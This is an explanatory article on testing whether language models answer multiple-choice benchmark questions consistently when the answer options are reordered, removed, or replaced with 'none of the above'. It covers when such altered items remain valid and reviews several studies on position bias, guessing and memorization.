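# Altering the answer options of multiple-choice questions to test whether language models answer consistently

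## Multiple-choice questions, their answer options and what consistency means

A multiple-choice question lists a few possible answers, from which the test-taker picks one. Schools and licensing bodies like the format because they can mark answers against an answer sheet without using judgement. Developers of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text, adopted it for the same reason. Many of their benchmarks (standard collections of test questions) consist of such questions. MMLU, among the best known, has about 14,000 of them across 57 subjects.

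One correct choice is weak evidence of knowledge. A model may pick the right option without the relevant knowledge, either by chance, because it tends to choose whichever option is listed third, or because the question and its answer appeared in its training text. Researchers therefore ask the same question again with options reordered, removed, replaced or added, and compare the answers.

### The parts of a question

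Test designers call one question, together with its options and its marked answer, an *item*. The text that poses the problem is the *stem*, the correct option is the *key*, and the wrong options are *distractors*. Here is an item with the stem "Which planet is the largest in the Solar System?":

- A. Venus
- B. Mars
- C. Jupiter
- D. Saturn

Jupiter is the correct answer. *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses these four options to distinguish an option's label (the letter C) from its content (the word "Jupiter"), and an alteration can move one without moving the other.

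Someone who picks blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time. This is the *chance rate*, 1 divided by the number of options. The real odds are often better, because test-takers can rule out weak distractors. In the planet item, anyone who remembers that Venus and Mars are small has only two options left to guess between. Good distractors are hard to write, and *Ontology-Based Multiple Choice Question Generation* calls them the most difficult part of the job for instructors. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) examined 514 four-option items from nursing examinations in Hong Kong. They counted a distractor as working if at least 5% of students chose it and weak students chose it more often than strong ones. Only 52.2% of the distractors passed, and about one item in eight had no working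 distractor.

### One item in five forms

A tester makes a *variant* of an item by changing its options. The table shows four variants of the planet item. NOTA stands for an option that reads "none of the above" or something equivalent.

| Form | Options | Correct answer | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A Venus, B Mars, C Jupiter, D Saturn | C, Jupiter | 1/4 |
| Reordered | A Saturn, B Jupiter, C Venus, D Mars | B, Jupiter | 1/4 |
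| Cut to two options | A Saturn, B Jupiter | B, Jupiter | 1/2 |
| NOTA added | A Venus, B Mars, C Jupiter, D Saturn, E None of the above | C, Jupiter | 1/5 |
| Jupiter replaced by NOTA | A Venus, B Mars, C None of the above, D Saturn | C, None of the above | 1/4 |

Reordering the options, cutting wrong options or adding NOTA leaves Jupiter as the answer, so these changes produce *key-preserving* variants. Replacing Jupiter produces a *key-changing* variant, in which a different option is correct and the tester knows in advance which one.

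The tester has to compare the content of the chosen options, not just their letters. A model that chooses Jupiter both times moves from C to B when the options swap places, so a program that compared only letters would wrongly count its answer as changed. In the last row the correct letter is C, as in the original, but the correct content is different, so the program would wrongly count two correct answers as the same answer.

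### Reading the model's choice

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to determine which option a model chose. The tester can end the prompt with "Answer:" and take the label with the highest probability of being the next token. If A and B get 0.05 each, C gets 0.60 and D gets 0.30, the choice is C. Alternatively, the tester can let the model write a response of any length and then assign the text to one of the labels.

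Probabilities always yield an option and show how close the decision was, but the tester needs access to them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, could get them for only one of the three models whose answers they compared, GPT-3.5-turbo. Written answers work with any model but must be parsed. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, keep parsing simple by using a prompt that requires the letter on the first line and an explanation after it. A program then reads the first token and strips any punctuation.

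When a model gives the letter of its answer before its explanation, writing the explanation can't improve the choice. This matters less for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they begin the answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with no constraint on its answer, 98.6% when the prompt allowed only a letter, and 95.5% with the thinking phase switched off. These settings can therefore change a score by a few points even when the options stay the same, so a tester measuring the effect of altered options should keep them fixed across all variants.

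### Accuracy and answer consistency

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. *Answer consistency* is the agreement between its answers to variants of one item, after allowing for any intended change of key. Four imaginary models show how the two come apart on the planet item:

| Model | Original | Reordered | Two options | NOTA added | Jupiter replaced | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
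| Consistently right | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter | NOTA | 5 of 5 |
| Consistently wrong | Saturn | Saturn | Saturn | Saturn | Saturn | 0 of 5 |
| Right by luck | Jupiter | Venus | Saturn | Mars | Venus | 1 of 5 |
| Unstable | Saturn | Jupiter | Jupiter | Saturn | NOTA | 3 of 5 |

A benchmark that uses only the original form of a question gives full marks both to a model that knows the answer and to one that guesses correctly. It also gives zero both to a model that firmly believes a wrong answer and to one that wavers between Jupiter and Saturn and picks the wrong one.

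The same four combinations occur with real models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, most of them from professional examinations. They altered the questions in ten ways, some in the options and some in the stem. In 84.5% of cases the model was right and consistent, and in 6.8% it was right on the original but inconsistent across the variants. Of the wrong answers, 60% were consistent.

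An average over a whole benchmark can also hide the difference. As Goliakova and colleagues point out, an average accuracy of 0.5 over several option orders can come from a model that answers half the items correctly in every order, or from one that has a 50% chance of getting each item right each time. In Ku's results, for example, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning) scored 56.7% with the options in their original order and 57.5% after a shuffle. Although accuracy barely changed, 150 questions went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right, together about 30% of the test. The corresponding counts for GPT-5 were 3 and 2.

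Ku reads the near-equal gains and losses as randomness rather than a preference for certain positions. His repeat tests support that: when he asked each question five times in the same order, the small model gave five identical answers on only 35% of the questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Some of the answer changes after a shuffle would therefore have happened without it. To tell how many, a tester needs to ask the unaltered question more than once.

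### Reasons for altering the options

Guessing is the simplest behavior to test for. A guesser gets the original planet item right one time in four, and both the original and reordered forms right one time in sixteen if the guesses are independent. Cavalin and colleagues calculate that the probability of guessing a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten is about one in ten million. A model with a fixed habit, such as always picking the first option, does not guess independently, so the tester has to vary the position of the correct option to catch it.

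Early work focused on models' reliance on the position and format of the answer options. Li and colleagues made D the correct answer to every question and swapped only options A and B. On a Chinese benchmark about maternity and infant care, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the first option in 41% of its wrong answers before the swap and 83% after it. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the options and, separately, replaced the letters with emoji. Platypus2-13b, an open model, answered 57.1% of the MMLU questions correctly in their original form, but only 37.6% correctly in all three forms. The second figure is an *all-correct score*, the share of questions for which a model answers every variant correctly.

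Newer models do much better on questions of fact with few options. In *Maya a1* (2026), the open model gemma4-31b changed its answer on between 0% and 2.4% of items, depending on the task, when the researchers rotated three or five options through every starting position. However, newer models still favour certain positions in some settings. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presents policy scenarios with the options in random order, so a model indifferent to position would choose each position equally often. In the two-option scenarios on arms control, a GPT model chose the second option 61.8% of the time and a Claude model 54.7%, while in those on nuclear proliferation both split almost evenly. Order can also matter more in longer lists. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) tests models that select from a given list, such as a list of user intents or tools,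 and reports that reordering four options reduces accuracy little, while reordering ten reduces it sharply for many systems. A good result on four-option exam questions therefore may not carry over to a model that picks among hundreds of tools.

Testers also want to detect when a model is recalling a published question. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet and can end up in training text. Cavalin and colleagues list this, along with random guessing, as a source of undeserved scores. A model that has memorized only that the answer to the planet question is C fails when Jupiter moves to B, but one that has memorized the word "Jupiter" passes every key-preserving variant, just like a model that knows astronomy. Removing Jupiter from the options makes that kind of recall less useful.

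Reordering the options also doesn't remove clues in their wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) asked three models to answer 400 legal questions from the options alone and moved the key through all four positions. The models' success rates stayed within 0.022 of those for the printed order, so whatever gave the key away was in its content.

### Altering the options rather than the stem

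Rewording a question can change its meaning without anyone noticing, although it seems a more natural test than altering the options, since people phrase the same question in many ways. For example, shortening the planet stem to "Which is the largest known planet?" leaves none of the four options correct, because astronomers have found planets larger than Jupiter around other stars. The answer sheet still has Jupiter, so a model that handles the new question properly is marked wrong, and the tester records an inconsistency that the test caused.

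*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that deliberately changes a question's correct answer through a small change in wording. Its prompt instructs a language model to rewrite the question as little as possible, leaving the options alone, so that a neighbouring option becomes the only correct one. The test doesn't measure how often a paraphrase changes the correct answer by accident.

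Cavalin and colleagues, at IBM Research Brazil, say they leave the stem unchanged because of this risk of error. Their method uses fixed rules to derive 26 versions of a five-option question. A program can shuffle the options or delete Mars without changing the stem, and it can keep track of Jupiter's new position.

The stem has to stand on its own for this to work. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* repeats the advice of item-writing experts that students should be able to form an answer before they see the options. They can do this with "Which planet is the largest in the Solar System?" but not with "Which of these planets is the largest?", where deleting Jupiter from the options changes the correct answer to Saturn.

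Rewording questions is still useful because a model could answer consistently under every reordering of the options and still change its answer when the question is reworded. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each question and used them to press a model to reconsider its answer. They chose rephrasings because these resemble real use more closely than stock follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" This is reasonable, since few people give a chatbot a lettered list. Checking the rewordings lowers the risk of error. Zhang and colleagues had a second language model check every altered question, and 98.8% passed, though a checking model may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. Altering options by rule is safer when nobody has time to read thousands of reworded questions.

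Altering the options can make an item invalid. For example, adding "the fifth planet from the Sun" to the planet item as a distractor gives it two correct answers, because that planet is Jupiter. The tester must therefore check that each variant is *valid*, meaning that it has exactly one correct answer, that this is the answer on record, and that it tests the same knowledge as the original. The tester then asks the model all the variants, using the same prompt and the same method of reading its choice, and scores the answers to each item together.

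## When an altered question is still a fair question

An item consists of a stem *s*, a list of options *O* and a key *k*. An alteration is a function that maps *O* and *k* to a new list *O′* and a new key *k′*. The resulting variant (*s*, *O′*, *k′*) keeps the original stem.

The function that replaces Jupiter with "none of the above" (NOTA) returns NOTA as the new key. This is right if the question asks for the largest planet in the Solar System, because that planet is no longer on the list. If the question is "Which of these planets is the largest?", the correct answer is now Saturn, but the function still returns NOTA, so a model that answers Saturn gets no credit.

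The function doesn't take the stem as input, so it can't avoid this mistake. Someone has to check that the new options still fit the stem.

### What makes a variant valid

A valid variant has exactly one correct option. Deleting "Jupiter" from the planet item without replacing it leaves no correct option. Adding "Jupiter or Saturn" makes two options correct, because that option is true whenever "Jupiter" is. The *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020) from NCCPA, the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, advises making options mutually exclusive, which would rule out this addition.

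The answer key must also mark the correct option. "Which of these planets is the largest?" breaks this condition when "none of the above" replaces Jupiter, because one of the remaining planets is still the largest of those listed. A program can cause the same error by shuffling the options without updating the letter in the key. If the original key was wrong, every variant that keeps its answer repeats the mistake.

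Answering the variant should take the same knowledge as answering the original. If a tester replaces Venus, Mars and Saturn with Paris, Rome and Berlin, Jupiter is still the only correct answer, but finding it only requires knowing which of the four is a planet. NOTA can cause a less obvious failure. A student who thinks that Neptune is the largest planet can't choose Neptune in the original item and will probably get it wrong. When NOTA replaces Jupiter, the same student rejects Venus, Mars and Saturn, chooses NOTA and gets full marks. *Writing Assessment Questions*, a Washington University in St. Louis guide for medical educators, warns that a question with NOTA among its options doesn't show whether the learner knew the correct answer.

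Few variants need exactly the same knowledge as the original. Choosing between Jupiter and Mars, for example, requires less knowledge than picking Jupiter out of four planets. How well a variant meets this condition is therefore a matter of degree, but a tester can at least reject a variant that someone could answer without knowing anything about the sizes of planets.

No option may refer to another by its letter or position. For example, suppose the question "Which of these planets has rings?" has the options A Jupiter, B Saturn, C Mars and D "Both A and B", so the answer is D. If a shuffle swaps Jupiter and Mars, D now means Mars and Saturn, which is wrong because Mars has no rings.

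"None of the above" has the same weakness. If it is the third option in the planet item and Jupiter is the fourth, it literally means that neither of the first two options is right. That is true, so the item has two defensible answers. Cavalin and colleagues shuffle the options after adding NOTA in some of their variants, so its exact wording matters in those variants. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses "None of the other answers", which means the same in every position.

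Options such as "I only" and "II only" still make sense after shuffling if the numerals refer to statements in the stem. They become confusing if the tester also relabels the options as I, II, III and IV. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this relabelling, among other alterations, to medical questions.

The alteration must not add a cue, which is anything that lets a test-taker find the key without the relevant knowledge. If the new distractors in the planet item are "asteroids" and "comets", only Jupiter fits the words "Which planet is". NCCPA also warns against a key that is longer and more detailed than the other options, and against words that appear in both the stem and the key. Replacing the distractors with very short ones can create a length cue even if the key stays the same.

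The position of the correct option can also be a cue. In one of their variants, Cocchieri and colleagues always put the correct option in position D. They chose D because it is the rarest position for the correct answer in their source datasets, so a model that has learned the usual pattern gains nothing. But a model that always chose D would get every question right. Similarly, if NOTA appears only where it is correct, a model could score 100% by always choosing it. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) avoids this by replacing one option at random with NOTA, which makes NOTA correct in some questions and wrong in others.

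Altering the options often changes the chance rate, which the tester needs to know to interpret the score. Of the 26 versions that Cavalin and colleagues make of a five-option question, ten have five options, eight have three and eight have two. A random guesser would therefore get a third of them right on average, so a tester who assumed the original question's chance rate of one fifth would mistake guessing for knowledge.

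An altered question may have no defined chance rate if the prompt doesn't say how many options to select. In one ReMedQA variant, the model has to select the three incorrect options out of four. There are four ways to choose three, so the chance rate is still 1/4. But if the prompt said only "select the incorrect options", a guesser's success would depend on how many options they tended to pick.

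### Questions about the most likely or best answer

A program could easily search for the phrase "which of these planets". In medical examinations, the same problem comes with ordinary, recommended wording. NCCPA advises question writers to use superlatives such as "most" or "best", so that only one answer is correct, and to tie the question to the options with "of the following". This advice is sensible for the original question, but it makes the correct answer depend on which options are listed.

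The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) in the United States has a good example. A 32-year-old man has had growing weakness in his arms and legs for four days, after a respiratory infection, and has no deep tendon reflexes. The question is "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. NBME notes that the other four diagnoses aren't wholly wrong, and ranks all five from least to most likely: poliomyelitis, myasthenia gravis, acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, polymyositis and Guillain-Barré syndrome.

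If NOTA replaces Guillain-Barré syndrome, polymyositis becomes the most likely diagnosis on the list. A doctor could reasonably choose polymyositis by taking "of the following" literally, or NOTA by considering what the patient actually has. The variant therefore no longer has one answer that all experts would accept.

A stem that can be answered without the options doesn't prevent this, since a good doctor would think of Guillain-Barré syndrome from the description alone. Before removing the key, the tester also has to check whether an expert would be tempted by one of the remaining options. An expert wouldn't be tempted in the planet item, since Saturn isn't even a partly correct answer for the largest planet in the Solar System.

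The problem also occurs outside medicine. Elhady and colleagues give the example "Which definition best describes media convergence?" The best answer is that different forms of media merge into a unified digital format, and the second-best is that large corporations buy up media outlets. Removing the best answer makes the second-best correct, so an answer key that lists "none of the above" would be wrong.

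Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to detect best-answer questions so that they could leave them unaltered. It flagged 20.3% of the questions in MMLU, 16.8% in the harder MMLU-Pro and 14.7% in MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated part of MMLU. It flagged between 3% and 5% in three other benchmarks, which test school science, common sense and truthfulness. Judged against the researchers' own reading of a sample of MMLU questions, the classifier flags slightly too many, at 19.6% compared with their 17.3%.

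Sánchez Salido and colleagues, who replace the correct answer with NOTA throughout MMLU, justify this by saying that all other answers are "incorrect by design". They filter out questions with options such as "all of the above", but not best-answer questions. If a fifth of their 13,346 MMLU questions are best-answer questions, it is doubtful whether NOTA is the correct answer to about 2,700 of them. A model that always chose the best remaining option on those questions could lose up to 20 percentage points for that reason alone.

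ReMedQA has a similar weakness. Cocchieri and colleagues describe their seven forms of each question as semantically equivalent, but one form replaces the key with NOTA. In their example, the stem about a beating muscle cell is "Which step is the most direct necessary component of relaxation for this cell?" and the key is the efflux of calcium ions. Heart muscle cells remove calcium partly by exchanging it for sodium, so with the key gone, a well-informed student could argue that "influx of sodium ions" is the most direct step still on the list.

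Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) were more careful in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct answer with NOTA in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing examination, and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that NOTA was now correct.

Key-preserving variants mostly avoid the problem. Guillain-Barré syndrome remains the most likely diagnosis if a program shuffles the list or deletes polymyositis. The method of Cavalin and colleagues has this advantage because it always keeps the correct answer among the options. Adding "none of the above" (NOTA) as a distractor carries some risk, though. As Washington University in St. Louis explains, each option must then be compared with everything that isn't on the list. If the stem only asks "What is the best treatment?", NOTA becomes a defensible answer even with the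 key still listed, because the best of five listed treatments may not be the best available.

### Checking a relation between two answers

Software testers use a similar idea called *metamorphic testing*. They usually test a program by running it on an input and comparing the output with the correct one. If nobody knows the correct output, they can instead run the program on two related inputs and check that a required relation holds between the two outputs.

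Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 37°, but does know that it equals the sine of 143°, because sin *x* = sin(180° − *x*) for every angle. If the program returns 0.60 for one angle and 0.80 for the other, it has a bug. Matching values don't prove the program is correct, since a program that returned 0.60 for every angle would also pass.

The same approach works for altered questions. Let *m*(*s*, *O*) be the content of the option that a model chooses when given the stem *s* and the options *O*. For a key-preserving variant with options *O′*, the relation is *m*(*s*, *O′*) = *m*(*s*, *O*). A model should choose the same planet again whether it first chose Jupiter or Saturn, so the tester doesn't need to know which planet is the largest. The relation applies only if the chosen option is still on the list. If the variant leaves out Saturn, a model that chose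 Saturn has to pick something else, and the relation doesn't predict which option.

For a key-changing variant, a model that chose the original correct answer should choose the new one: if *m*(*s*, *O*) = *k*, then *m*(*s*, *O′*) = *k′*. When "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces Jupiter, a model that chose Jupiter should switch to NOTA, while a model that chose Saturn should stay with Saturn, which is still available. The tester needs the answer key, at least to know which option to replace.

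Researchers often check correctness and the relation together. Cavalin and colleagues count how many answers match the answer sheet. Cocchieri and colleagues do this too, but they also report the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in all seven forms, whether right or wrong. Like the faulty sine program, a model can do well on that measure by making the same mistake every time.

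*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* includes a test that needs no outside answer key for the altered question. The researchers ask a model to edit a question so that all the original options become wrong, for instance by changing "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?", and to add "none of the above" as the correct answer. The same model then answers the edited question. If it doesn't choose "none of the above", its two outputs conflict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, so its score was not clearly different from chance.

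In such a conflict, the model may have answered a good question wrongly, or it may have answered correctly after an edit that left one of the old options right. The researchers checked the outputs with an automated verifier and some manual review, and report that malformed ones were rare and didn't explain the results. An invalid variant creates the same ambiguity when a program alters the options by rule. For example, a model might answer Jupiter to "Which of these planets is the largest?" and then Saturn once "none of the above" (NOTA) has replaced Jupiter. Both answers are right, but they break the relation, under which the second answer should be NOTA.

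The sine program should return the same number every time for the same angle, so one broken relation is enough to reveal a bug. A language model's answer may change even when the question doesn't, as in Ku's repeat runs, so one broken relation is not enough to reveal a fault in the model.

### Harder questions can still be valid

A variant can meet every condition and still be harder than the original. In the original planet item, it's enough to recognize Jupiter as the largest planet. When NOTA replaces Jupiter, the test-taker has to rule out Venus, Mars and Saturn. If a student judges any single option correctly 95% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the student gets all three right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). The score falls by about nine points although the student's knowledge is the same.

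A student who vaguely remembers that Jupiter is very big chooses it when it's on the list. When it's missing, the student may settle for Saturn, which is also very big. On a single item, the two answers count as a disagreement and can look like inconsistency, even though the same partial knowledge led to both.

Easier variants have the opposite effect. Suppose a model always ranks the planets in the order Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus, and chooses the highest-ranked one available. It gets the original question wrong. If the tester removes Saturn, the model chooses Jupiter and gets the question right, so its accuracy rises even though its ranking hasn't changed.

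Researchers disagree about how to interpret lower scores on NOTA variants. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well, because the clinical reasoning is the same. All six models they tested in early 2025 did worse, by 9 to 38 percentage points, and they take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. Elhady and colleagues, by contrast, expect it to be harder to notice that the right answer is missing than to select it, and they use NOTA to make benchmarks more difficult. They also cite research on students, who tend to avoid "none of the above" even when it's correct.

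The second view seems more plausible as a starting point, since students have the same trouble. It means that a lower score alone can't show that a model was matching patterns. The differences between models are more informative. On the same 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points and Llama-3.3-70B lost 38, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the whole explanation. But Llama-3.3-70B might be worse at ruling out options, which is a skill in its own right. Giving the same variants to people would help, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest for future work. If doctors lost ten points on the altered questions, for example, a similar drop in a model would be unremarkable.

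### Risks by type of alteration

The table lists common alterations with the conditions that each is most likely to break.

| Alteration | Conditions at risk | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | No option refers to another | "Both A and B" now refers to different planets |
| Put the correct option in the same position every time | No new cue | A model that always chooses D gets full marks |
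| Change the option labels | No option refers to another | An option labelled II reads "I only" |
| Remove distractors | Same knowledge; known chance rate | Only Jupiter and Mars remain, and the chance rate rises from 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Add NOTA as a distractor | Exactly one correct option | A better treatment exists that isn't on the list |
| Replace the key with NOTA | Correct answer on record; same knowledge | Polymyositis is now the most likely diagnosis listed; a student who thinks Neptune is the largest planet gets full marks |
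| Write new distractors | Exactly one correct option; no new cue | "Jupiter or Saturn" is also correct; "asteroids" doesn't fit the stem |

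## Reordering, removing and pairing the existing options

An item's existing options can produce many variants. Suppose the planet item has a fifth option, Neptune. If a tester always keeps Jupiter but varies the distractors and the order of the options, there are 260 possible lists of two to five options. Testing a model on all 260 for every question in a benchmark would be expensive. Cavalin and colleagues use only ten of them and add 16 lists that contain NOTA.

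### Rules for making the 26 variants

Their generator has three operators. Reordering changes the sequence of the options, deletion removes some of them, and inclusion adds an option that leaves the correct answer unchanged, such as NOTA. Combining the operators gives seven methods:

- *Shuffled* puts all the options in a random order.
- *With NOTA* puts NOTA in place of one distractor, and does this once for each distractor.
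- *Decoupled* pairs the key with one distractor and deletes the rest, again once for each distractor.
- *Decoupled with NOTA* adds NOTA to each of those pairs as a third option.
- *With NOTA shuffled*, *Decoupled shuffled* and *Decoupled with NOTA shuffled* do the same and then shuffle the result.

The table applies these rules to the five-option planet item, assuming that unshuffled lists keep the original order and that NOTA comes last when added to a pair.

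| Method | Lists before shuffling | Options per list | Variants, including shuffled forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and Shuffled | Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune | 5 | 2 |
| With NOTA | NOTA, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune / Venus, NOTA, Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune / Venus, Mars, Jupiter, NOTA, Neptune / Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, NOTA | 5 | 8 |
| Decoupled | Venus, Jupiter / Mars, Jupiter / Jupiter, Saturn / Jupiter, Neptune | 2 | 8 |
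| Decoupled with NOTA | Venus, Jupiter, NOTA / Mars, Jupiter, NOTA / Jupiter, Saturn, NOTA / Jupiter, Neptune, NOTA | 3 | 8 |

An item with *A* options has *A* − 1 distractors. The rules produce one full list, *A* − 1 lists with a distractor replaced, *A* − 1 pairs and *A* − 1 pairs with NOTA, for a total of 1 + 3(*A* − 1) lists. Each list comes in two orders, so there are 2 + 6(*A* − 1) variants. For *A* = 5, that means 13 lists and 26 variants.

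This total has to include the original question, since the seven methods alone give only 25. Cavalin and colleagues don't say this next to the formula, but when they repeat an analysis using only the five-option variants, they count ten, which is right only if the original is included.

One of their ranges doesn't fit the formula. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, they give 2 to 12 options per question and 14 to 74 variants. The formula gives 8 variants for 2 options and 68 for 12, and it gives 14 and 74 only for 3 and 13 options, so either the option counts or the variant counts must be wrong. Their ranges for the other benchmarks fit, for example 14 to 20 variants for MMLU questions with 3 or 4 options.

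Some of the 26 variants may also be identical. A random shuffle of two options leaves them in place half the time, so on average two of the four shuffled pairs would repeat an unshuffled one unless the program rejects such shuffles. Repeating a question helps check for randomness in the model's answers, but it does not test the effect of order.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variants. Cavalin and colleagues use 1,273 five-option questions from MedQA, so testing one model on all the variants takes 33,098 queries.

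### Comparing variants that differ in one respect

Each of the 13 lists has an unshuffled and a shuffled form that differ only in order. If a model does worse on the shuffled forms, the change of order is the likely cause, apart from random variation between runs. One shuffle per list is too few to say much about a single question, but differences between individual shuffles average out over a whole benchmark.

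The unshuffled lists are weaker evidence against memorization because Jupiter is third in the original list and in the four unshuffled lists where NOTA replaces a distractor. A model that has memorized only "the answer is C" gets all five lists right.

The effect of NOTA is harder to separate from that of list length, because all eight three-option variants contain NOTA. If a model does better on the pairs, the cause might be the absence of NOTA or the shorter list. A list such as Mars, Jupiter, Saturn would help to tell which, but the rules produce no three-option lists without NOTA and no four-option lists.

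The pairs are most useful for identifying a specific confusion. In the earlier example, the model ranks Saturn first and Jupiter second, so it gets the 12 variants that include Saturn wrong and the other 14 right. This pattern shows one stable mistake, though the total of 14 alone could look like wavering. If another model chose Jupiter in all four pairs but Saturn in the full list, a fixed ranking of the planets couldn't explain its answers, and the tester would have reason to suspect the length of the list or the position of the options.

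"None of the above" is always wrong in this set, which rewards models that avoid it. A guesser who never chooses it gets 40% of the variants right on average, rather than a third.

### Shorter and longer lists

In *Beyond the Answers*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) varied the number of answer options. They tested LLaMA2-13B, Baichuan2-13B and ChatGPT 3.5, all now several generations old, on 452 questions from MMLU and 967 from MedMCQA, a dataset of medical questions. They expanded each question into 37 forms, over 52,000 in total. They deleted distractors at random to shorten a list to three or two options, and added meaningless tokens, which can't accidentally be correct, to lengthen it to six, eight or ten. They presented each list of *n* options in *n* different orders, which accounts for 33 of the 37 forms.

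The table shows accuracy on MedMCQA, in percent, with each list in a single order and no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | 2 options | 3 options | 4 (original) | 6 options | 8 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.9 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 33.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 59.9 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 44.6 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 56.8 |

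Deleting distractors raised every model's accuracy, but it also raised the chance rate. Accuracy can be adjusted for this by subtracting the chance rate and dividing by 1 minus the chance rate, so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect performance 100%. If a model either knew the answer to a question or guessed blindly, its adjusted score would be the same for any number of options. ChatGPT 3.5's score was fairly stable, at 43% with four options, 45% with three and 38% with two. LLaMA2-13B's fell from 24% to 20% and then to 2%, so with two options it did barely better than chance.

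A strong preference for one position in two-option lists could explain that drop, because the model would then ignore the content. Partial knowledge doesn't explain it, since a model that can rule out some distractors should do better when fewer remain, even after the adjustment.

The two-option results need some caution, though, because the reported figures conflict. According to Wang and colleagues' consistency score, ChatGPT 3.5 changed its answer between the two orders on only 13% of the MedMCQA questions. Since it was right on 69% in one order, it must have been right in both on at least 56%, but they report 37%.

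They also tried a more targeted deletion, replacing the wrong option a model had chosen with arbitrary tokens and asking again. The models then chose the correct answer in 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Choosing at random among the three remaining real options would give 33%. So the models often had some idea of the right answer, but in many cases removing the wrong option they had chosen wasn't enough for them to find it.

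Padding a four-option question with six meaningless options lowers the chance of guessing correctly at random from 1/4 to 1/10, but a test-taker who recognizes the nonsense still has the same four options to consider. Accuracy should therefore hardly change, and it hardly did for Baichuan2-13B and ChatGPT 3.5 on MedMCQA, where the largest gain was about one point.

On MMLU the reported gains are much bigger. Baichuan2-13B rose from 70.21% with four options to 75.45% with ten, and ChatGPT 3.5 from 65.00% with four to 83.33% with eight. Position bias could produce a real gain. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, except that 10% of the time it picks the last option regardless of content. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four positions, this bias lowers its score by 7.5 points. If the tester adds nonsense options to the end of the list and the model never picks them,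 it can recover those points. Padding the list can also move the correct answer to a position that the model favors.

But it isn't clear that there was a gain. Most of the reported MMLU accuracies are impossible on a set of 452 questions. For instance, 376 correct answers would be 83.19% and 377 would be 83.41%, so no whole number of correct answers gives 83.33%. I would put little weight on the increase until someone reproduces it.

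The all-correct scores for MMLU do fit 452 questions, and they fall as lists get longer. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 44.7% of the questions correctly in all four orders of the original list, but only 29.2% in all ten orders of the ten-option list. Part of that fall comes from the larger number of orders. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering correctly in each order would get all four right 81% of the time and all ten right 60% of the time. Using the same number of orders for every list would isolate the effect of length.

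An unfamiliar format can also lower scores. LLaMA2-13B's all-correct score on MMLU with the ten-option lists was zero when the prompt contained no solved examples, but 29.0% when it contained five, close to its 31.0% with four options. The model could evidently answer many of the questions, so the zero mostly reflects trouble with the format.

### Judging one option at a time

A tester can remove the comparison between options by asking about each one separately, with questions such as "Is Jupiter the largest planet in the Solar System?" and "Is Saturn the largest planet in the Solar System?" Wang and colleagues did this with questions that a model had already answered correctly in all four orders, turning each question into one true statement and three false ones.

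Even on these questions, the models accepted many of the distractors. Baichuan2-13B did worst, accepting 51% of the MMLU distractors as true, while ChatGPT 3.5 accepted 32%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models choose the most correct option without treating the others as wrong. To support this, they measured the probability that two of the models gave to "yes" for each option. Baichuan2-13B averaged 66% for the correct option and 61% for the most tempting distractor.

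That gap would be wider with an average distractor, since they used the highest of three values each time. The models also clearly distinguished between right and wrong options. Baichuan2-13B answered yes to 88% of the correct options and 51% of the distractors. Multiple-choice questions require only a ranking, but true/false questions also require a cutoff, and a model that ranks the options well can still have a cutoff that is far too lenient.

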